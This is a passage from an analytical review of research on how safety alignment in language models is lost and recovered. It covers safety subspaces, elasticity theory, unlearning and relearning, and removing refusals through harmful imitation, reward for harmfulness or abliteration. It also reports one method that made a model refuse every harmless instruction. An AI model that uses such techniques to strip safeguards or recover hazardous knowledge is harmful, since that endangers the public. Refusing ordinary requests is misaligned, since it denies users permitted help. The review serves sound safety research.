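Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, did make that comparison, in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. They took the alignment difference for each model, then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on harmful answers and on mathematics problems. They repeated this with pretrained models that they had trained only for safety. If the weights contain a separate safety subspace, meaning a set of directions that affects only safety, then alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both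 change the weights along those directions, and mathematics training should not.

Ponkshe and colleagues first measured the share of a weight change's energy that lies in a given subspace, where energy is the sum of the squared entries. For example, the change (3, 4) has energy 9 + 16 = 25, and 9/25, or 36%, of it lies along the first axis. They found the strongest directions in the alignment difference using singular value decomposition, which splits a weight change into perpendicular directions and ranks them by size. Harmful and mathematical changes had the same share of their energy in these directions, and that share was no larger than in random directions.

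The second measure, mode subspace overlap, compares the strongest directions of two weight changes. It keeps enough directions from each to cover a chosen share of the energy. If Q_V and Q_W hold the k_V and k_W directions kept, the overlap is

‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. It is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random planes would score about 0.02, so 0.5 would be a large overlap.

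Every pair of weight changes overlapped more than chance predicts, but alignment and harmful fine-tuning were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematics training, possibly because both were short runs from the same aligned model, while the alignment changes came from a developer's much longer training. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the models trained only for safety, safety training and mathematics training overlapped most.

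Ponkshe and colleagues also kept only the part of a fine-tuning change that lay along the strongest alignment directions. This part had more effect on both harmful answers and mathematics than an equally large part along random directions. They conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to the alignment directions and that these directions have no special link to safety. When they mixed harmful examples into mathematics training and removed the alignment directions from the resulting change, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. The results also held for a model they trained for safety with a different algorithm.

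In Llama 2 7B, the choice of directions made much more difference to harmfulness than to mathematics. Keeping half of the directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness when they were the strongest alignment directions, but only 21% when they were selected at random from the alignment difference. The figures for mathematics were 60% and 50%. Alignment and harm may therefore be more closely connected in this model than the paper's summary suggests.

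The overlap measure also cannot distinguish a weight change from its reverse, because Δ and −Δ span the same subspace. Even an overlap of 1 would not show that harmful fine-tuning reversed the alignment change. A low overlap is more informative because it rules out a change of −cΔ, which would score 1. Because the measure uses only the strongest directions, it could miss a small part of the weights with a large effect on behaviour, such as the sparse set that Orgad and colleagues linked to harmful answers.

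Behaviour gives a different view of the same models. GPT-4o-mini scored their responses to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), with these averages:

| Model | Pretrained | Aligned | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.13 | 2.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.27 | 1.74 | 3.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.27 | 1.55 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.53 | 1.47 | 2.16 |
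| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90 | 1.30 | 2.12 |

In four of the five models, harmful fine-tuning moved the score toward the pretrained level without reaching it, which is compatible with a partial return to pretrained behavior. Qwen 2.5 7B's score went past that level, which a return alone can't explain. The gap is small, though, and a pretrained model that gives off-topic answers may score low for reasons unrelated to safety.

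Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the sign directly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, but with harmless training data. An example's gradient is the list of numbers that determines how training on it changes each weight. They compared the gradients of ordinary instruction examples with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones, θ₀ − θ_A, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen 2.5 7B's final layer, the cosine similarity averaged 0.276 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.244 for those in the middle of the range. The corresponding averages in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.104 and 0.102, and in the middle layers of both models the similarity was close to zero. Bach and colleagues call this preliminary support for a return to the pretrained weights, but it is weak at best.

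The outputs moved further than one would expect from the weights. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen's output distribution was closer to the pretrained model's (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to the aligned model's (0.25). Llama's stayed much closer to the aligned model's (0.14) than to the pretrained model's (0.51). Bach and colleagues found that large gradients tended to come from tasks with very short answers, where the aligned model would have written more. Some of the drift may therefore be a loss of the assistant's wordy style, with no direct connection to safety.

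Other researchers have reported drift toward the pretrained model after training on insecure code, so the drift is not limited to harmless data. But none of these results shows that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights along −Δ, and the overlap results are evidence against this. A model can return to something like its pretrained behaviour through different weight changes.

### Why adding a safety vector can restore refusals

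If safety has no subspace of its own, it may seem odd that adding a safety vector repairs a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on instructions in three languages, on code and on mathematics, all of which made it less safe. They describe each fine-tuned model as

θ_A + t − λs,

where t is the change that the task needed, s is the safety vector and λ is how much safety the model lost. Adding γs leaves a loss of (λ − γ)s. If fine-tuning had removed 0.8 of the safety vector, for example, adding 0.5 of it back would leave 0.3 missing.

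On three existing sets of harmful questions, this lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with small adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models with all their weights fine-tuned. Within each type of fine-tuning, the same vector was used for every task. So a vector derived from harmful training counteracted safety losses caused by harmless training, which suggests the two kinds of loss have something in common.

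For this to work, the vector only has to make refusal more likely, but it can have other effects as well. Suppose fine-tuning has left the two-weight model at (3, 0), with its helpfulness intact and its safety gone. Adding an impure safety vector of (−1, 2) gives (2, 2), which restores safety but reduces helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar loss when they tried Bhardwaj and colleagues' method on Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning the model to sort questions by topic. Refusals on one set of harmful requests rose from 4% to 33%, but sorting accuracy fell from 63% to 25%. With LSSF, the model refused every request in the set and its sorting accuracy was 64%.

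LSSF does better because it filters the safety vector first. Zhou and colleagues run the aligned model on harmful requests paired with refusals, record each layer's outputs, and find the main directions in those outputs. They keep only the part of the safety vector that lies along these directions. In the example, this would turn (−1, 2) into something close to (0, 2).

Zhou and colleagues took their directions from the model's activity on harmful requests, and they conclude that these directions are isolated from general ability. This seems to contradict the result of Ponkshe and colleagues, who took their directions from weight changes instead. LSSF's results show that a filter can protect the measured abilities in the tested models, but not that the filtered directions carry only safety.

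Ponkshe and colleagues explain the refusal direction in a similar way. A direction can strongly control refusal in one model, at one layer, without belonging to a stable subspace that holds only safety. They count successful steering as evidence of local control and dispute only the claim that such a subspace exists. They studied only linear subspaces, so safety might still be separable in some more complicated way.

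### The elasticity theory

A model could return to its pretrained behaviour without reversing the weight changes that alignment made, and Ji and colleagues offer a theory of why it might. They call this tendency elasticity. It consists of resistance, meaning that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, and rebound, meaning that a model returns faster the further it has moved from that distribution.

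The theory treats a language model as a compressor. A better predictor can store text in fewer bits, because a token it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress that text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and when it compresses several datasets together, the largest has the most influence on the result.

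Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. They derive that as the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, alignment degrades on the order of 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

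To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points along the way. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Going backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the backward direction might look easier only because the earlier versions wrote simpler text. Since every saved version came from partway through fine-tuning, no run ended at the pretrained model.

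The evidence for rebound is stronger. Besides the safety experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews positively and then fine-tuned them on negative reviews. The scores of models with more positive training again fell faster at first and ended up lower. The effect grew with size in Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining in successive versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, as the theory predicts.

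The fast initial fall may have a simpler explanation that doesn't require a pull toward the pretrained model. A model with a lot of positive training gives negative text a very low probability, so each negative example produces a large gradient and a large change in the weights. This explanation is consistent with Bach and colleagues' finding that examples with large gradients did the most damage to safety, but it doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended up lower than the others.

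The theory also makes strong assumptions. Ji and colleagues say its main limitation is assuming that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. The mathematics also has a sign problem. The paper defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it interprets a higher value as worse. This does not affect the ratio k, but the claim that later fine-tuning damages both datasets depends on that interpretation.

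A more basic problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real training goes through them in order. Suppose half of 999,000 pretraining examples contain refusals, and all 1,000 alignment examples do. A model that fitted the combined data would refuse 50.05% of the time, so alignment would have almost no effect. Real alignment works much better than that, presumably because it comes last. The theorem therefore can't literally describe how a model trained in sequence behaves, though it may still be right that small datasets are easier to overwrite.

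The elasticity theorem also doesn't explain why a model would become more harmful than its pretrained version. It covers how much a model loses of its pretraining and alignment data, whatever the new data contains, so it can explain only why alignment disappears. Ji and colleagues also ran the film-review experiment in reverse, with negative training first and positive training second, and the models rebounded in the same way. If that carries over to safety, undoing harmful training should be about as easy as undoing alignment.

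## Relearning what a model was made to forget

If a little training returns a model to its old behaviour, that may be because the behaviour never left the weights. Research on unlearning offers a way to test this. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, such as private details, the text of a novel or information that could help someone build a weapon. Relearning is brief further training after which the model shows the removed knowledge again. Facts are better for this test than refusals, because a model that names an invented author's book when nobody has retaught it the title must have kept the title in some form.

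### Hiding knowledge and erasing it

Researchers call the material to remove the forget set and the material to keep the retain set. An ideal unlearning method would produce the same model as training on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes too much compute, so researchers adjust the existing model instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make each token of the forget set less likely.

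A model can stop giving an answer and still hold the information behind it. Suppose the final layer scores the right answer 2.0 and a wrong answer 1.8. Lowering the right answer's score by 0.3 makes the model choose the wrong one, though the earlier layers that computed which answer was right haven't changed. Such a change suppresses the answer, whereas erasure would leave nothing in the weights that could help the model recover it. Asking the model questions can't distinguish suppression from erasure, because the model fails either way.

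### The control that relearning needs

Relearning on the forget set is weak evidence by itself that a model retained the material, since any working model can learn from text that contains the answers. A better test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the material, after giving both the same training. Suppose both models start by answering 5% of questions about the forget set correctly. After training on the same 50 examples, the unlearned model answers 70% correctly and the other model 25%. The 45-point gap is evidence that unlearning left some trace of the material in the model. If both had reached 70%, the examples alone could explain the recovery.

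A stricter test holds some facts back. The researcher makes a model unlearn 100 facts, retrains it on 50 of them and asks about the other 50. A never-saw model should gain nothing on the facts held back, unless it can infer them, so a gain in the unlearned model points to a surviving trace. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, state the same expectation: a model retrained without the forget set should not recover it from harmless data. (This is a different group from the Yoon, Park and Ritter who compared the cost of safety across languages.)

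A control model that never saw the forgotten facts is easy to make when those facts are invented. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. A model can learn about these authors only from the researcher's own fine-tuning, so a copy fine-tuned on 190 of them can serve as the control for the other ten.

For real knowledge, the nearest equivalent is data filtering, which means deleting documents on a subject before pretraining. This control is imperfect because filters miss some documents, and a capable model can work out some missing facts from related ones. Someone could also teach a filtered model the subject later by training it on the deleted documents. But the model would be learning the subject for the first time, so training it on text that lacks the answers should not enable it to give them.

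A failure to relearn is harder to interpret than a success, because a model too damaged to learn anything would fail as well.

### Scores and internal state after relearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied whether relearning restores a model's internal state or only its scores. In their main experiments, they trained Yi-6B to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen 2.5 7B to unlearn mathematics problems. They used six methods: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with either of two terms that protect the retain set, negative preference optimisation (a more controlled relative of gradient ascent) with and without such a term, and training on random labels. Some models received a single unlearning request and others up to 100 in a row. For relearning, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the models on as much data as the forget set contained.

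They sort the outcomes by two differences in score:

Δᵤ = score before unlearning − score after unlearning

Δᵣ = score before unlearning − score after relearning.

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero. Combining these two distinctions gives four classes, and unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

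Xu and colleagues compared activations using CKA and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's main direction before and after training. Mean PCA distance is how far a layer's average activation moves in the plane of the original model's two main directions, averaged over all layers. If the average activation moves 3 units along one direction and 4 along the other, the distance in that layer is 5. To compare weights, they used Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight, which is large for weights that strongly affect the predictions.

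A single unlearning request changed Yi-6B's internals very little. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 65.4% with gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate, while CKA and PCA similarity stayed close to 1. Relearning brought accuracy back to about 77% for two of the other methods. Xu and colleagues class these cases as non-catastrophic, but gradient ascent also lowered accuracy on the retain set, which it was meant to preserve, from 65.5% to 54.0%.

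A hundred requests did far more damage. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B after unlearning and then after relearning on the forget set. Distance is the mean PCA distance from the original model, measured on forget-set text.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy (originally 78.9%) | Retain accuracy (originally 65.5%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
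| Middle | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| Highest | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, accuracy recovered fully, and relearning moved the activations 78% of the way back to their original state in one case and 88% in the other. At the highest rate, neither accuracy nor the activations recovered. Similarly, Fisher information mostly recovered after moderate unlearning but stayed far below its original level after aggressive unlearning.

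The distance that remained at the lower rates may be a lasting effect of unlearning, or just the effect of another round of training on the forget set. Forget accuracy ended slightly above its original level, which suggests the extra training had some effect of its own. Fine-tuning the original model on the same data, without unlearning first, would help separate the two explanations.

Xu and colleagues explain the difference between reversible and irreversible cases by how errors combine across layers. In a network with two layers of one weight each, where unlearning adds an error E to each weight W, the product becomes

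(W₁ + E₁)(W₂ + E₂) = W₁W₂ + W₁E₂ + E₁W₂ + E₁E₂.

If both weights are 1 and both errors are 0.1, the three error terms are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. If both errors are 3, the terms are 3, 3 and 9, and the interaction between layers is the largest. Real networks are not simple products, so this is an intuition and not a proof, but it fits the results for mathematics. At one learning rate, gradient ascent reduced Qwen's score on a school mathematics test from 80.1% to zero. Relearning restored it to 77.8% after six requests but left it at zero after 100.

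They also propose mean PCA distance as a warning sign, because a large distance after unlearning predicted a poor recovery. This held for gradient ascent within one model, but their figures show that it doesn't hold across methods. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, one run of gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.56, and forget accuracy then recovered to 77.2%. A run of negative preference optimisation moved them less, by 1.26, but accuracy recovered only to 43.6%.

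The term "irreversible" also calls for some caution, because relearning can itself damage a model. In one Yi-6B run with few requests and a high learning rate, forget accuracy was still 77.0% after unlearning but fell to 61.6% after relearning. Relearning also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 37.8% to 7.3%. When a model fails to recover in such a run, relearning may have damaged it more than unlearning did.

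Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal class with a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. After 50 requests, it lowered Yi-6B's forget accuracy to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised this only to 31.5%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is fair because this test withheld the forget set, a tenth of which had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Calling the result non-catastrophic is generous, since retain accuracy also fell by 14 points.

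### How much of the recovery is memory

Xu and colleagues ran another experiment that bears more directly on whether the model retained any of what it was made to forget. After gradient ascent had reduced Yi-6B's forget accuracy to zero, they retrained the model on data from the forget set, data from the retain set, or unrelated text. With 10% as much data as the forget set contained, accuracy rose to 67.3% on forget-set data but stayed below 0.1% on the other two. With as much data as the whole forget set, it reached 79.2% on forget-set data, 75.9% on retain-set data and 65.7% on unrelated text.

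The 65.7% may partly reflect hidden memory, since unrelated text can't teach a model the abstracts it has forgotten. But some of the recovery is likely general language ability returning, which would help a model with any scientific abstract, even one it had never seen. The model had probably lost much more than the abstracts. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same treatment cut its score on common-sense questions from 73.1% to 19.6%, about what guessing would give. Xu and colleagues did not test a model that had never seen the abstracts, whose accuracy on the forget set would show how much of the 65.7% was memory.

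Prompting the collapsed model differently, showing it examples from the forget set and compressing its weights all recovered almost nothing. Only further training restored the model. A model can therefore pass every test that changes its weights little or not at all and still be easy to restore with further training.

### Recovery from text that lacks the answers

Two years earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, designed experiments to distinguish relearning from learning. Previous studies had often retrained models on text that answered the test questions. Hu and colleagues chose text that did not contain the answers, and called the resulting recovery benign relearning.

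Researchers fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. For each of the ten, they picked one book, removed every question and answer that mentioned it, and retrained the model on part of what remained. After light unlearning, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Recovery became harder with more unlearning, and it declined past 40 steps of relearning. The model could hardly have guessed the titles of invented authors' books, so their recovery is good evidence that light unlearning had left them in the weights.

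In a similar test, Hu and colleagues made Llama 2 7B memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter book and then unlearn it. Retraining the model on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, brought back some of the original wording.

Another test covered hazardous knowledge, in which a judge model scored answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and retraining on general public information raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. The judge rated the quality of the answers, so the averages do not show how many recovered answers were accurate.

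A toy experiment suggests how benign relearning works. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly as a pair. They then used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark" after it. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them.

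How often the pair recovered depended on how often it had appeared in the original lists:

| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

This comes close to a control model that never saw the pair, though even the model that never recovered the pair had seen it once. The relearning text never contained the completed pair, yet recovery ranged from none to complete, depending on how strongly the model had originally learned it.

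The relearning data can be even less related to what it restores. According to Yoon and colleagues, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn the business questions in a general-knowledge test, then restored the answers by training it on other subjects, such as chemistry. Chemistry questions do not teach business facts, so here too the facts must have survived unlearning.

### Sentence structure and topic

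Hu and colleagues thought relearning worked best with data related to the forgotten material. In a later benchmark called BLUR, which sorted relearning data into three levels of relevance, the most relevant data did restore the most. But Yoon and colleagues noticed that larger datasets produced more updates to the weights, because BLUR trained for one pass through each. When they gave every dataset the same number of updates and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, placeholder Latin restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

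Yoon and colleagues then separated topic from sentence structure. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on TOFU and made it forget ten authors, with questions asking for an author's full name as the target. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. To measure resemblance they used

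similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text),

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Born in Rome" and "Born in Oslo" are 12 characters long and differ by four edits, so their similarity is 0.67. The same-author set averaged 0.23 against the target questions, and the same-wording set averaged 0.45.

The same-wording set restored more of the forgotten names than the same-author set under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-wording set restored names within a few updates, while the same-author set restored none, however long the relearning continued. This is surprising because the same-author set contained the forgotten names, in questions such as where a named author was born.

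An answer in TOFU has a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, in this case the name. The same template appears in many answers, and unlearning by gradient ascent raised the model's loss on template words more than on names. Relearning on questions with the same wording brought back the names because it restored the template.

Yoon and colleagues checked this without any relearning. They gave the unlearned model the template and let it supply only the next words, and it produced the right name in about 90% of cases. The model could still produce the name, but it had mostly stopped beginning the sentence that led to it. This may also explain Deeb and Roger's result, since business and chemistry questions in the same test share a format.

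Rewording the forget set before unlearning removed much of the weakness. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the target questions in many ways, which forced the model to suppress the names as well as the template. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, relearning no longer brought the names back. Supplying the template produced the name in 30% of cases at step 25 and in none after that. The model may have erased the names, or it may have suppressed them in a way these two tests can't detect.

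### Related and unrelated data

Another family of methods acts on activations. In *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the unlearning method is representation misdirection, which trains a model to move its activations for forget-set text toward a chosen target and to leave other activations where they were. With h for an activation on forget-set text, v for a direction and c for a strength, the target is

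h_target = h_original + c·v.

If the original activation is (1, 1), v is (0, 1) and c is 10, the target is (1, 11). The added 10 is large enough to obscure whatever the second number encoded. In most earlier work v is a random direction, but Dang and colleagues also tried directions that represent concepts, such as truthfulness or refusal.

Unlearning with a random direction lowered Zephyr 7B's average score on multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 25.6%, close to guessing, while its general-knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. A small amount of further training on the text used for unlearning, or on text about closely related subjects, restored the hazardous knowledge, but training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not.

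This seems to conflict with the result of Xu and colleagues, whose model regained most of its accuracy after training on unrelated data. The models' condition before relearning may explain the difference. Their Yi-6B model had collapsed on everything, so training on any text could repair it. Zephyr still worked normally outside the forget set, so unrelated text had nothing to repair. If that is right, recovery from unrelated data is better evidence of general damage than of hidden knowledge. The unlearning methods also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

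Relearning on cybersecurity text also raised the model's biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, compared with 63.9% before unlearning. The cybersecurity text could not have taught the model biology. The model had unlearned both subjects in one run, with the same kind of push on its activations, so training that undid the push for one subject probably undid it for both. Recovery across subjects was much weaker when the target direction represented truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

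Dang and colleagues accept that their method may mask knowledge without erasing it. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), described unlearning methods in general as hiding knowledge.

### How far the comparison with alignment goes

Benign relearning has a close parallel in alignment. Harmless fine-tuning made many of Cao and colleagues' aligned models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also restore harmful answers after researchers have deleted the weights that produced them. In each case, the model regains a behaviour that the new data did not teach, as one would expect from Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory.

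However, recovery is weaker evidence of storage for behaviour than for facts. A model that produces an invented book title must have stored it, because there are countless possible titles and only one is right. Compliance is a single general tendency, so a model trained to answer every ordinary request may start answering harmful ones too, whether or not it had kept an older tendency to comply. If a model stops refusing after harmless fine-tuning, that does not show that it has returned to an earlier state.

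Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge, so anything that relearning brings back counts as a failure. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold an answer but leaves the knowledge in place. Yoon and colleagues compared the two on TOFU by training some models to decline questions about the forgotten authors. These models stopped giving the names sooner than the unlearned ones did, but they also recovered more of them during relearning, nearly all within a few steps. Because the questions concerned fictitious authors, the result is evidence about refusal as a way to forget, but it is little evidence about how firmly models refuse harmful requests.

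The two targets can overlap in practice. When Dang and colleagues used the refusal direction as the training target for hazardous knowledge, the share of harmless instructions that Llama 3 8B Instruct refused in their test rose from 3.8% to 100%. The training was aimed at a body of knowledge, but it also changed how the model responded to unrelated requests.

The never-saw control can also be used to test alignment, with refusal as the behavior to be relearned. A researcher could reverse a model's alignment, train it for safety again, and compare its progress with that of a similar model receiving safety training for the first time. If the reversed model learned faster, that would show that the reversal had left some alignment behind. Huang and colleagues ran a version of this test and found that models with more original safety training relearned safety faster. By the standard used in research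 on unlearning facts, their reversal had suppressed part of the alignment without erasing it.

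## One model made to comply in three ways

It is hard to tell from separate papers whether removing alignment and training toward harm produce the same model, because each group uses its own models, requests and judges. Kabir and Tiganj avoided this problem by taking two aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and making each comply with harmful requests in three ways.

In the imitation route, the model learned to reproduce harmful answers written elsewhere. In the reinforcement learning route, it wrote its own answers to the same requests, and training made an answer more likely if a judge model scored it as more harmful. The third route, abliteration, projected out the refusal direction.

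Imitation and reinforcement learning both train the model to serve harmful requests, but by different methods, while abliteration only removes something from the model. If the aim of training determines what kind of model results, the two trained models should resemble each other and differ from the abliterated one. If the method matters more, the two trained models should differ from each other.

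### How closely the models match

GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. All three methods led to scores near 5. Qwen averaged 4.99 after reinforcement learning and 4.54 after imitation.

Kabir and Tiganj had to compromise even to get this match. Reinforcement learning reached the compliance ceiling fairly quickly, but short imitation runs left the model noticeably less compliant, and longer ones did more damage to its other abilities.

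On a second pool of harmful requests, they also checked whether the compliant answers were valid, since a model can comply by making up an answer. The table gives percentages of all requests in that pool.

| Model | Outcome | Aligned | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Complied | 23.6 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 68.7 |
| Qwen | Complied with a valid answer | 19.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
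| Llama | Complied | 23.3 | 46.0 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama | Complied with a valid answer | 21.8 | 30.9 | 66.4 | 60.0 |

The three Qwen models complied at similar rates, but Llama complied far less often after imitation than after the other two routes, and its compliant answers were less often valid. The Llama models therefore fail the first test of sameness, at least on these requests, so Qwen gives the fairer comparison.

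### What each route cost

The most striking difference is on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Qwen scored 71.3 before any change, 9.1 after imitation and 69.4 after each of the other two routes. The model seems to have lost most of its ability to do arithmetic after imitation.

Kabir and Tiganj also report GSM8K scores from a more lenient method that doesn't require answers in a set format. Qwen scored 83.8 before imitation and 74.6 after. The aligned model scored 12.5 points higher under this method than under the stricter one, so the scoring must account for some of the difference between the two sets of figures. If both sets describe the same imitation model, it could still do most of the arithmetic but had stopped giving its answers in the expected format.

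The table below uses the lenient GSM8K scores. The instruction-following test measures whether a model obeys explicit requirements, such as a word limit. In the hate-speech test, the model judges whether a statement is hateful.

| Test | Model | Aligned | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Qwen | 68.9 | 24.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| | Llama | 60.3 | 23.6 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
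| Coding | Qwen | 85.4 | 71.3 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| | Llama | 68.3 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| School mathematics | Qwen | 83.8 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| | Llama | 76.9 | 2.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 62.9 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| | Llama | 55.0 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 50.8 |
| Judging hate speech | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 |
| | Llama | 84.9 | 43.2 | 76.0 | 83.0 |

After imitation, Llama scored like a broken model, solving no coding problems and almost no mathematics problems, even under the lenient scoring. Qwen lost much less in both subjects, but its instruction-following score fell by almost two thirds, which is consistent with format causing a large part of its trouble on GSM8K.

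Format can't explain everything, though. Kabir and Tiganj scored the multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model didn't have to write anything. Qwen's score on a multiple-choice test of social bias still fell from 77.2 to 44.7 after imitation.

Reinforcement learning and abliteration both left coding and mathematics nearly intact. Both had side effects elsewhere, but these differed between the two models, so neither method was reliably less damaging. Qwen became much worse at judging hate speech after abliteration and barely changed after reinforcement learning, while the reverse was true of Llama. Llama also lost 15 points on the bias test after reinforcement learning, compared with two after abliteration.

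### Whether the models still recognise harm

A model that answers a harmful request may not have recognised it as harmful. To test this, Kabir and Tiganj showed each model a request, told it not to answer, and asked it to choose a label for how clearly the request broke policy, how firmly an assistant should refuse it, or how much usable harmful guidance it sought. The models trained by reinforcement learning largely kept the aligned model's judgements, but the judgements were weaker after training by imitation.

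This could mean that imitation damaged harm recognition, or that the imitation models, which had become poor at following instructions, struggled with the task's unusual instruction to reply with only a label. The hate-speech scores are similarly ambiguous. Llama's 43.2 is lower than guessing between two labels would give, so the model may have favoured one label regardless of the statement.

However, a model that fails a spoken audit may still have the information about harm. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, probes still detected harm in three models after harmful imitation. One of them, the same Llama model, complied with 97% of a set of harmful requests. That was a different training run, so it can't show what happened in Kabir and Tiganj's models.

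Asking the models about themselves was even less informative. Most of the Qwen versions rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever their real behaviour. The aligned Llama, which usually refused, described itself as more likely to comply than a typical assistant.

### Asking the model to reflect on safety

Kabir and Tiganj then tested whether the models would use what they recognised. A new prompt told each model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, then give only its final answer.

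After reinforcement learning, this prompt of a few sentences cut Qwen's average harmfulness score from 4.99 to 1.53, close to the minimum of 1. The model trained by imitation had seemed almost as harmful, but the same prompt lowered its score only from 4.54 to 4.29.

Reinforcement learning seems to have left much of the model's alignment in place and changed only its default behaviour. Research on unlearning partly supports this interpretation, because when a prompt alone can bring back a behaviour, training has usually suppressed it rather than erased it.

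However, the fall from 4.99 to 1.53 may have a simpler explanation, because the prompt comes close to telling the model to refuse. A helpful-only model, which was never trained to refuse, might also turn down harmful requests under this prompt, since it follows instructions and has learned from pretraining which requests people consider dangerous. Running the prompt on such a model would show how much of the fall requires surviving alignment.

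The same problem affects the imitation result. Qwen scored 24.9 for following instructions after imitation and 66.8 after reinforcement learning. If the imitation model ignores most instructions, it will probably ignore an instruction to reflect, whether or not it recognises harm. A harmless instruction of similar length and difficulty would be a useful control. Without that control, the reflection test shows that a safety prompt works on one model and not the other, which matters for safety, but it doesn't show that this difference comes from how they represent harm.

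### Similarity of activations

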